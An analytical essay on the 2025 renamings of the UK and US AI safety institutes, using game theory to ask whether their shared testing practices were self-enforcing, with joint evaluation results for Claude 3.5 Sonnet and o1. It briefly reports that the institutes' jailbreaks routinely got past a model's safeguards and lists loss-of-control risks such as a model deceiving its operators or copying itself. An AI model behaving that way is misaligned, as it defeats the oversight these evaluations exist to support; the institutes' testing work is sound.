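# The 2025 renaming of the UK and US AI safety institutes as a test of self-enforcing convergence

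## What had the two institutes agreed on before 2025?

The UK institute and the US center are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Both began in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute, and within a year their staff were testing the same unreleased models and publishing the results side by side. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US Commerce Department renamed its body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the fall of 2026.

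The renamings offer an unusual test of why governments keep to a shared practice. Each side may have gained enough from matching the other that neither had a reason to leave, or the two governments may simply have liked the same project at the same time. An outside observer can't distinguish these explanations while politics in both countries stays the same. The test therefore depends on what the two institutes shared when the politics did change, which was rather less than the word "joint" on their reports suggests.

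### What a testing institute does

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In some evaluations, staff give the model a long list of questions and grade the answers. In others, the model works as an agent. Software gives it a task and some tools, the model proposes a command, and the software runs that command inside a sealed virtual machine and returns the output. This repeats until the model solves the task or runs out of steps. Specialists may also test a model in their own subject or red-team it, which means searching for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The trade association techUK (2024) also listed human uplift tests among the UK institute's early methods. These tests assess how bad actors could use a system to do real harm.

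A pre-deployment test is an evaluation that an outside body runs before the developer releases the model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a UK government paper, gives two reasons for a government to run such tests. Most testing of the strongest systems took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody else could verify the results, and some tests need secret knowledge that only a state holds. The paper adds that the tests would not be pass/fail, and that the institute was "not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

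The two institutes could hardly have promised each other more, because neither could require companies to provide their models. The UK institute relied on a pledge by leading AI companies to give "priority access" to the team that became the institute. The US institute relied on memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. All the institutes' joint work on unreleased models therefore depended on companies continuing to agree to it.

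### One word, two lists of risks

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute on November 1, 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The British government launched its own the next day, at the close of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK institute was an existing research team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million and a new, permanent name. The US institute was a new office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, which had been writing standards for more than a century. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, still promised that the two would work "in lockstep", in a statement accompanying the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

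UK officials defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, to one person or to the whole world, and of any kind from physical to economic. They defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attackers who would disrupt, damage or steal them. Both were in the UK institute's mandate from the first day.

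The founding paper also set out four areas for early tests:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, weapons, persuasion or disinformation
- societal impacts, such as bias, privacy harms, manipulation and damage to democracy
- system safety and security, which in practice meant finding out how easily safeguards break
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or help build more powerful systems

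The American side had no such list. The U.S. Department of Commerce's founding announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), describes the institute's tasks as developing standards for "safety, security, and testing", developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments where researchers could study emerging risks and known impacts. That wording allowed work in all four British areas but did not require any of it. In November 2023, the two governments shared the word "safety", an interest in the most advanced models, and a stated wish to align.

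### From the memorandum to the Network

Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on April 1, 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) gives its main points, all stated as intentions. The two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes. They also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information across all their work, within the limits of national law and their contracts. Only the joint test is specific enough for an outsider to check whether it happened.

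Seven weeks later, at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, a wider group of ten countries and the European Union agreed on a text that the UK government published as *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They stated an ambition to build an international network and undertook to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods. Neither complementarity nor interoperability requires a common test. Two institutes can complement each other by running entirely different tests, and their methods are interoperable if each can use the other's tools and results.

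That same month NIST released the US center's strategic vision, which was based on two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The Seoul signatories had similarly called safety a key element of responsible innovation.

The British were ahead in testing. By its third progress report, the UK AI Safety Institute had hired 23 technical researchers and begun pre-deployment tests. In June 2024 it tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute, according to Anthropic's model card, as quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. (The poster suspected that the British testers had only shallow access, but was guessing from what Anthropic left unmentioned.) The US institute followed on August 29, when it announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI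 Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies would provide access to major new models before and after release, and the US institute would work closely with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements. From then on, both governments could test the same unreleased model at the same time.

The Network launched in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024. NIST's (2024) fact sheet for the launch lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the US center as first chair. Compared with the parties to the Seoul statement, the list adds Kenya and omits Germany and Italy. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, which had been part of the American mandate from the start. The members also agreed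 that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria settle very little, because probably no institute would object to any of them.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used the phrase "AI safety" at least ten times without defining it. The members hoped for "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations" and named four priorities: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. They qualified each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Ten governments could sign the statement without first agreeing on what safety covered, which was surely part of the phrase's appeal.

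At the San Francisco meeting, the Americans also announced that the US institute would lead a taskforce on the national security risks of AI, with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency. The institute was already doing a good deal of security work while it still had "safety" in its name.

### What the first tests had in common

The Network's first joint exercise is the best evidence of what the partners stood to gain by matching their methods. In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same model, Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B, through three public benchmarks. The Network's members acknowledged that at least two of these were probably too easy by then to reveal much about a strong model, but they did not see this as an obstacle because they were studying the testing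 rather than the model. The teams met weekly, recorded their settings, and used two software platforms, Inspect (built by the UK institute) and Moonshot (from Singapore), to see how well they worked together.

The first benchmark was GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams then exchanged code and logs and found that the gap came from how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long it let the model reason before cutting it off. Singapore's score went from 89.9 percent to 96.2 percent, compared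 with 94.8 percent for the British team and 96.4 percent for the American team.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions to catch a model that makes things up, the gap was larger and no bug lay behind it. The Americans scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the British at 73.3, on a measure that combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. The US team had let the model reason step by step and had spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two gave it basic instructions and no such reasoning. Nobody had made a mistake here. The teams had made different choices about how hard to push the model, and better debugging would not have closed the gap. They responded by reporting a range of scores across the different strategies. (The third benchmark, on fourteen languages, says less about matching, because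 only the Americans ran it. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.)

A nine-point difference on a reading test is harmless. But if the test measured how much a model helps with a cyberattack, one government might find the model well below some level of concern while the other found it well above. Without a common method, neither could tell whether they disagreed about the model or had only prompted it differently. Matching their methods therefore benefits both governments.

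It is therefore striking how little the two institutes matched their methods when they tested unreleased models. They tested two in late 2024, reporting on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19 and on OpenAI's o1 on December 18. Both evaluations covered biology, cyber, and software and AI development, and the Claude evaluation also covered safeguards. Within each area, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel, which seems fair.

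The two institutes at least shared a testing procedure. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that staff first tried their tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results for faults that might be holding the model back. Staff then adjusted prompts and environments, ran the full set, and reviewed the results. The institutes had limited time, gave Anthropic their first findings before release, and warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release. Anthropic confirmed the tests of its model in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, and OpenAI did the same for its own model in its *o1 System Card* (2024).

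The main scores are below. "Best other" is the highest score among the older models that the same institute ran for comparison.

| Who tested, and on what | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level tasks from 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them private | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
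| US: improving machine-learning models, public tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering, private tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning, private tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The two governments' cyber results conflict. The upgraded Claude did slightly worse than the best older model on the American tasks but clearly better on the British ones, while o1 was well ahead on the American tasks and level on the British ones. This disagreement should not be overstated, because on a set of 40 challenges, scores of 32.5 and 35 percent differ by one solved challenge, and the standard error on such a score is about seven percentage points. Still, the results cannot be combined, and whether Claude appears to have become a better hacker depends on which government's tasks are used.

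The British figure for o1 also differs between documents. The technical report on that model by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46 percent, but the summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36. Claude had scored 36 a month earlier, so a copying error is possible. More oddly, the best of the four older models used for comparison scored 46 percent in the December o1 exercise, although the UK institute had tested the same four in November and none had scored above 36 percent at apprentice level. NIST gives no reason on either page. The testers had reworked their agent software because the early version of o1 had trouble with tools and formatting, which may explain the change. Scores could therefore shift by ten points within one institute, in one month, on what looks like the same set of tasks.

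The institutes' biology results can't be compared, because the UK institute withheld its findings on both models. The US center gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude mostly scored well below human experts, but with bioinformatics tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The center found that o1 generally performed about as well as the best older models, and that it too did better with tools.

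Separate tests have some advantages. Private tasks cannot leak into a model's training data, and two different sets of tasks test more than one set run twice. In the safeguard tests, the US institute attacked Claude with public jailbreaks and the UK institute used a mixture of public and private ones. Both routinely got past its defenses, and their agreement is stronger evidence because the attacks differed. The two institutes had also begun to share tools. For o1, the US institute rebuilt its public cyber benchmark to run on agents based on Inspect.

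The two exercises tested biology and cyber, which come from the first of the four British risk areas, and safeguards, which come from the third. They also tested AI development, which touches the fourth because the British had listed the building of more powerful systems under loss of control. Neither exercise dealt with the second area, which covers bias, privacy and democracy. The range of risks the partners worked through together was already much narrower than the British definition of safety, and most of it would have fitted fairly easily under "security".

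These numbers are all out of date as measurements of AI. Epoch AI's *o1* ranks the model first of the 86 it tracked at release and 124th of 248 since. The numbers still provide a baseline for the institutes' cooperation, which looked fragile even then. Within ten days of the first joint report, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether the work would suffer from doubts about the US center's future and from Britain's apparent retreat from requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

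By January 2025 the two bodies shared:

- the word "safety", in both names and in every agreement between them, though only the British had defined it
- a working list of risks: biology, cyber, AI development and, for one model, safeguards
- a testing procedure and some software, but mostly not the tasks
- three completed exercises, two on unreleased models and one, with Singapore, on an open model

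They had only promised:

- a common approach to evaluations, in methods as well as in aims
- exchanges of staff, which they had undertaken to "explore"
- full sharing of information, which in public had stopped short of British biology results
- a shared scientific basis for risk assessment, beyond the six adjectives
- more joint tests of unreleased models, for which they would need the companies' consent each time

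## What would make their agreement self-enforcing, and how could a change of politics test it?

Neither government could compel the other to keep their shared practices, so if those practices lasted after January 2025, something other than enforcement must have sustained them. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have long asked what that could be, usually with examples such as traffic rules and railroad gauges. Their work supports fairly definite predictions about which practices should survive a change of politics.

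### How people settle on a practice without a referee

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. Most of an informal sample, apparently in New Haven, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) calls such an answer a focal point. It stands out enough that each person expects the other to choose it, and expects the other to have the same expectation of them.

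A focal point needn't be fair. In another of Schelling's games, two players won money only if both chose heads or both chose tails. Heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and tails reversed the prizes. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, who accepted the smaller prize because a mismatch paid nothing. Schelling thought that precedent and the status quo similarly influence even negotiators who can talk freely, since both sides need a recognizable place to stop. A negotiator can ask "If not here, where?" even without a better argument.

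The name "AI Safety Institute" had this kind of prominence once two governments were using it, and any country founding a third institute could easily copy it. That may explain how the name spread, but it doesn't show whether a government would keep the name once it became a liability at home.

The philosopher David Lewis drew on Schelling to define a convention, in a 1969 book of that name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis held that a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if the members of a group all know, and all know that the others know, that:

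- everyone follows it
- everyone expects everyone else to follow it
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions
- everyone prefers that all follow it, provided that all but one already do
- everyone would prefer that all follow some incompatible alternative, if all but one followed that instead

In a group of two, "all but one" means the other party. The last condition makes a convention arbitrary, and the word "safety" easily meets it, because two "security institutes" could have signed much the same memorandum. Testing procedures meet it only in part, because some ways of extracting a final answer from an AI model's text are clearly better than others, whatever the partner does. The condition about preferences fails if one government comes to dislike a practice that the other still likes, and the definition is then of little help in predicting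 what happens next.

### Coordination, collaboration and bargaining

Political scientists asked what happens when preferences differ. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) distinguishes two reasons for governments to give up deciding alone. One is a coordination problem, in which more than one outcome would be stable and both sides most want to avoid a mismatch. *Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990), which reprints the essay, gives the example of English in air traffic control. A pilot and a controller may speak any language they share, but international rules guarantee that they can always fall back on English. Stein calls such an arrangement self-enforcing because "any actor that departs from it hurts only itself".

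In a collaboration problem, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. Game theorists call the two-party version the prisoners' dilemma. Stein's main example is arms control, where an agreement has to define cheating and give each side a way to detect it.

The two kinds of departure also differ in how visible they are. A government that cheats on an arms treaty wants to hide it, while one that abandons a coordinated practice does so openly. Stein interprets the open departure as a government's attempt to push its partner toward a different arrangement, even at a loss to itself. Renaming an institute is a very public form of departure.

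*Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal 1985) compares the two problems formally and finds that they differ in how stable and adaptable the resulting arrangements are, how much formal organization they need, and what part a dominant state plays. *Global Communications and National Power* (Krasner 1991) examines the role of power in agreements on radio, satellites and telephone networks. Governments mostly agreed that some common arrangement would benefit them all but fought over which one, and Krasner explains the outcomes by their interests and relative power. A practice can therefore be self-enforcing once it exists and still favor whichever side was strong enough to choose it.

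Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to sorting problems into one category or the other. He argues that almost every attempt at cooperation begins with bargaining, because many possible agreements would be better for all sides than none, but the sides rank them differently. Most attempts then also face a problem of enforcement. Governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more to lose by cheating, which helps enforcement, but they also have more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will live with those terms for years.

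The economist Lester Telser's account of self-enforcement is looser than Stein's, which counts only the immediate harm a party does itself by leaving. Telser also counts what the partner may do about it later. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, holds that a party stops if its current gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. Nobody outside the agreement judges violations, and the injured party's only recourse is to end the arrangement, according to Telser (1987) in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*.

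Suppose the US center gave up a shared testing procedure and the UK institute responded a year later by withholding its results. Fear of that response could make the agreement self-enforcing in Telser's sense. It would be self-enforcing in Stein's sense only if the center lost something as soon as it gave up the procedure, such as the ability to compare its scores with British ones. The payoff model below uses Stein's sense because it is the more demanding test.

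### Two quantities

Let *b* be the matching benefit, meaning what a government gains from using the same word, method or procedure as its partner. Let *d* be the domestic payoff, meaning what it gains at home by abandoning the practice, whatever its partner does. One government's choices then pay as follows:

| | Partner stays | Partner leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | *b* | 0 |
| Leave | *d* | *d* |

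If its partner stays and *b* is at least *d*, a government does at least as well by staying as by leaving. When that holds for both governments, the shared practice is self-enforcing. If *b* equals *d*, a government loses nothing by leaving, so the practice is only weakly stable and any small extra reason to leave could end it.

Suppose two governments each gain 1, in arbitrary units, from sharing a name. While politicians in both countries are content with the name, the domestic payoff from dropping it is 0, so both governments keep it. Then the name becomes unpopular with one government's supporters, and that government's domestic payoff from dropping it rises to 2. This is more than the 1 it gains from keeping the name, so it drops the name.

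A shared test method might have a matching benefit of 3, since governments that can't explain a gap like the one on the Network's reading test can't use each other's results. Suppose the political change that ended the name also raises the domestic benefit of abandoning the method from 0 to 1, perhaps because a new minister wants a purely national procedure. Keeping the method is still worth more, at 3 against 1, so the government keeps it.

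This difference between practices makes a political shock informative. If the two governments cooperated only because they both liked the project, everything connected with it should weaken when they cool toward it. If they kept their practices aligned because each benefited from matching the other, they should drop only some of those practices, starting with the ones that are easiest to abandon.

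A government that starts to doubt its partner may leave even without a large domestic payoff. Let *p* be the probability that the partner stays. Staying is then worth *p* times *b*, and it beats leaving only if *p* is greater than *d* divided by *b*. For the test method, that threshold is one in three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar situation, the stag hunt. Two hunters get 2 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, and a hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the other does. A hunter should go after the stag only if the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. An election could therefore end a practice that both governments still want, by making each unsure that the other will stay.

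The simple comparison assumes that the domestic payoff recurs, as it might if ministers have to say an unpopular name at every summit. If the payoff is a single day of good headlines, Telser's rule applies, and the government should compare it with the total of all future benefits of matching. Suppose matching brings a benefit of 1 a year, and each year's benefit counts for 80 percent as much as the previous year's. The benefits are then worth 5 in total, so a one-time gain of 3 from a new name isn't worth taking. But if the government comes to think that the partnership has only an even chance of lasting each further year, and discounts for nothing else, the benefits are worth 2 and the same gain is worth taking.

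### When would the two move together?

A government that leaves a shared practice still has to choose a replacement, and its partner may choose the same one. One of Schelling's maps had a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. Partners are likely to choose the same alternative if one stands out to both, and different ones if several look equally plausible.

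Adding information can change which option stands out. Schelling asked people to split a $25 tax bill with a partner, without talking, when one had an income of $100 and the other $150. Most proposed a split of $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most split the bill equally instead. The incomes were the same, but the new details had made a proportional split less obvious.

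Unlike Schelling's players, the two governments could talk and see each other's moves. Their difficulty was more likely a conflict of interest, which the payoff model can represent with one more number. Suppose both have given up the old name and each has a favorite new name worth 2 in its own politics. If each uses its own favorite, both get 2. A government that adopts its partner's favorite instead gets the matching benefit of 1 plus whatever that name is worth in its own politics.

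If the partner's word is worth 1.5 at home, a side that adopts it gets 2.5, more than the 2 it gets from keeping its own word alone. The partner gets 3, so both gain from sharing either word, though each would prefer to share its own. Krasner found this type of conflict in communications, and power or timing may settle it. If the partner's word is worth only 0.5 at home, adopting it yields 1.5, so each side keeps its own word. This can happen without any misunderstanding, and more talking would not bring them together.

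The result is different for a test method. If matching is worth 3 and a government's favorite new method is worth 1, the government would adopt its partner's method even with a domestic penalty of 1, because 3 minus 1 is still more than 1. A large matching benefit thus discourages governments from leaving and brings them back together if they do.

Britain renamed its institute about four months before the United States renamed its own, so Washington could have followed. Schelling's experiments suggest that a first proposal carries great weight when matching matters. In one game, players had to pick the same letter without discussion after one of them had proposed R. Eight of the nine players who received this proposal chose R, which paid them $2, although a match on L would have paid them $5. Britain's new name was in effect a first proposal, but the US Commerce Department chose neither "safety"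 nor "security". If its officials considered matching at all, they must have put a low value on a common name.

### Predictions for each layer

Fearon warns that most of the work in this kind of theory is deciding what the parties' preferences are, and that the theory itself offers no guidance on this. If the institutes dropped a practice, it would be easy to say afterward that *d* must have been larger than *b*. The values in the following table are therefore based on what was known about the partnership by January 2025, and on a guess that the new politics would favor security and national advantage over talk of safety. They are illustrative, and only their order matters.

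| Layer | Assumed values | Reason | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | *b* = 1, *d* = 2 | Staff can work together under different names, but ministers have to use the name in public | Governments drop it, and share a new one only if it pays in both capitals |
| Scope: biology, cyber, AI development | *b* = 2, *d* = 0 | Both institutes already tested these, and they fit a security mandate | Both keep them |
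| Scope: bias, privacy, democracy | *b* = 0, *d* = 1 | The British listed them, but the two institutes never tested them together | A government that dislikes them drops them, at no cost to the partnership |
| Test methods | *b* = 3, *d* = 1 | Without a common method, neither can interpret the other's scores | Both keep whatever they really shared |
| Joint exercises | *b* = 2, *d* = 1 | Two teams find more than one, but a partner's withdrawal wastes the preparation | They continue if each thinks the other more than 50 percent likely to take part |
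| Publication of results | *b* = 1, *d* = 1 | Reports issued side by side are more credible, but each government also gains by controlling what it discloses | None |
| Access to unreleased AI models | *b* and *d* do not fit | Each side may gain most by holding back while the other shares | Disputes, unless the terms are clear and each side can check them |

The table's predictions would be wrong if the governments kept a common name while their methods drifted apart. They would also be weakened if every layer collapsed at once or none changed, since either would fit the simpler theory that cooperation follows political favor.

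The strongest claim is in the row on test methods, but it doesn't apply to the tasks themselves, which mostly differed from the start. If the institutes' task sets still differ in 2026, that won't be evidence that the institutes have diverged.

### Why access may be a different problem

In the payoff model, a government that leaves receives *d* whatever its partner does. Early access to AI models may not work that way, because a government that withholds what it learns does best when its partner still shares. Suppose each government gets 3 when both institutes promptly share everything they learn from unreleased models. If one government withholds its findings while its partner shares, it gets 4 and the partner gets 0. If both withhold, each gets 1.

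Each government now does better by holding back, getting 4 rather than 3 if its partner shares and 1 rather than 0 if it doesn't. Yet both would prefer sharing, which gives them 3 each, to both holding back, which gives them 1 each. Stein calls this a collaboration problem and argues that it requires a definition of cheating and a way to detect it. Cheating would be difficult to detect here. For example, outsiders can't tell from the published reports how much the Americans saw of the biology findings that the UK institute withheld.

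Access could equally be a bargaining problem in Fearon's sense. Both governments may prefer any reasonable arrangement to none and still disagree about who sees a new AI model first, how long the tests may take and what the testers may publish. If they expect to depend on the arrangement for many years, each has more reason to hold out for better terms. A long quarrel over access would then be no evidence that the eventual agreement would not be self-enforcing.

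These two-party games all leave out the companies, which could stop joint testing by refusing to take part, however large the matching benefit was. Anthropic and OpenAI are also both American, so Washington had more ways to press them than London did. The access layer is therefore a poor test of self-enforcement, though it may be a good test of how much power each side had.

### Other reasons a practice might last

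Surviving a political shock doesn't prove that a shared practice was self-enforcing. Stein gives several reasons why international arrangements can outlive the interests that produced them. Governments reconsider these arrangements only occasionally, because deciding takes time and effort. They have already invested in setting them up and might need them again. They may also want a reputation for keeping to established practice. These reasons, which can be grouped as habit, would all produce what looks like stability from outside.

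Each side might also want the practice regardless of what the other does. Stein calls this a no-conflict situation and concedes that some standardization, perhaps including the common calendar, may be an example. The American testers might have used the UK institute's Inspect because it was good software, and might have kept using it even if the British had abandoned it. In that case, the benefit of matching the British would not explain why the Americans used it.

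The practice might also rest on one side's leverage. Stein imagines a rule under which Cadillacs always cross an intersection first and Volkswagens wait, and calls this "coordination for the powerful". The Volkswagen drivers obey to avoid a collision, but they had no say in choosing the rule. If the UK follows the US because it fears losing access to American companies or intelligence, its practices will match those of the US for as long as that fear lasts.

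The most useful observation is what one institute does after the other has changed something:

- If the matching benefit matters, the institute left behind soon follows or drops the practice too, and the one that moved pays an immediate price, such as scores it can no longer compare.
- If each wants the practice for its own sake, the institute left behind carries on.
- If habit is at work, the institute left behind also carries on, but only until a budget round, a new director or a formal review makes somebody ask why.
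- If leverage is at work, the same side makes the adjustment every time, and it stops doing so when the other side's hold weakens.

If a practice really is self-enforcing, nobody leaves it, so nobody can observe the departure that would prove the point. The best substitute is to watch small changes. Institutes often revise software, replace worn-out tasks and alter grading rules, and an outsider can sometimes see whether the partner follows. The American switch to Inspect for the o1 cyber tests was one such change. The Americans went to some trouble to use a British tool, which counts a little against the idea that the stronger country always gets its way. But the switch doesn't show whether they adopted Inspect because matching the British was useful or because they thought it was better software. To tell, one would need to know whether they would have switched if the British had been using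 something else.

Some outcomes would not settle the question, even with careful observation. A method that no politician ever noticed has not faced a higher domestic payoff, so its survival would not show that the agreement is self-enforcing. If both governments independently came to prefer "security", each would use the word regardless of what the other did. If the institutes stopped publishing joint work, that work might have ended or become secret. And if a government cut its institute's staff by half, joint exercises could lapse for lack of people even though *b* and *d* had not changed.

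### Two unequal shocks

The political changes in the two countries differed. The United States had a new administration in January 2025, which could have altered everything in the payoff model at once: what the government gained at home by dropping a practice, how much its officials valued matching the British, and how long either side expected the partnership to last. Surviving the new administration would therefore have been a hard test for a practice, but if a practice ended, any of these three changes could have been the cause.

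Britain had no change of government at the time. Labour had been in office since July 2024 and had run the institute under its old name for about seven months before renaming it. Perhaps the word "safety" had become more of a political liability in Britain. Or perhaps ministers concluded that it would soon be unwelcome in Washington and dropped it early to stay close to the US.

If the cause was domestic, Britain gave up the shared word because it gained too little from matching the American name. If ministers were anticipating Washington, they valued matching a great deal and gave up the word because they expected the shared term to change. The dates fit both explanations, since the British renaming came a few weeks after the change of administration in Washington but before the American renaming. Evidence of what ministers and officials said to each other in those weeks would help, as would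 evidence that Washington already preferred "security" when London chose it.

A change of party can't explain the second American renaming, in the fall of 2026, because the same administration had chosen the previous name. In that respect, it is a cleaner case than the first.

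## What changed in the names and mandates in 2025?

The first changes came in Washington, though the US institute kept its name for several months. One of Donald Trump's first acts on returning to office in January 2025 was to revoke President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. On January 23 Trump signed his own order, which gave White House advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* puts that deadline in late July.

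The US institute stayed open throughout. Its most detailed instructions came from a national security memorandum that Biden had signed in October 2024, and they make a better baseline than the vague founding announcement of 2023. The memorandum, available from the American Presidency Project, made the institute the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. The institute was to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and other areas as appropriate, while the Energy Department was to handle nuclear risk. Where appropriate, the tests were also to address privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression, and the safety of individuals and groups.

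### Paris, February 11

According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the theme of the first summit in 2023. He added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported his warning that too much regulation could cripple the industry. He also promised that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship".

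Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, and CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* attributes their refusals to "very different reasons". The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. The British government agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. It did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

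### Munich, February 14

Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, UK technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the British institute. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, attributes the new name to the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", and gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples.

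Kyle was using "security" in a new sense, to mean the security of the country and its citizens, which included much of what the British and US governments had previously called safety. In 2023 the British government had defined AI security as the protection of AI systems from attackers. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) describes a similar definition in Biden's memorandum, which kept "AI safety" for the broader task of reducing harm.

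Two parts of the announcement were organizational. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes that AI could make easier, starting with the production of child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defense ministry's research arm, to assess what advanced models can do in areas of science with military uses. The work with the laboratory may have begun before the announcement. Kyle (2025) used the present tense in a February 24 letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, writing that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with the laboratory.

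The tense used to describe the exclusions also affects whether they sound new. The press release says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which sounds like a change of policy. In the speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and are not deciding what counts as bias, which sounds like a description of their existing job. In his later written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He told an interviewer, in a video report by Brooksl, that he was renaming the institute to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

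He had a point about the work. The two joint tests of late 2024 covered biology, cyber, AI development and safeguards, and left bias alone. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise insisted that its focus had been on security from the start. But the UK government had put biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's four areas for early tests in 2023, and had suggested that it might build techniques to analyze training data for bias. Meyer adds that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks. So Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change" was roughly right about the published joint tests and wrong about the mandate. (Kyle told Onwurah that other programs in the department would deal with bias, naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.)

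Free speech does not appear among the 2023 test areas, so Kyle was ruling out work that the UK institute had never listed. The Biden administration, however, had asked the US institute to consider risks to freedom of expression.

The press release alone was also misleading about part of the mandate, because none of its examples involved people losing control of AI. In an article published before Kyle's speech in Munich, Meyer wrote that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". Kyle then said in the speech that the staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Both documents of February 24 repeated a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

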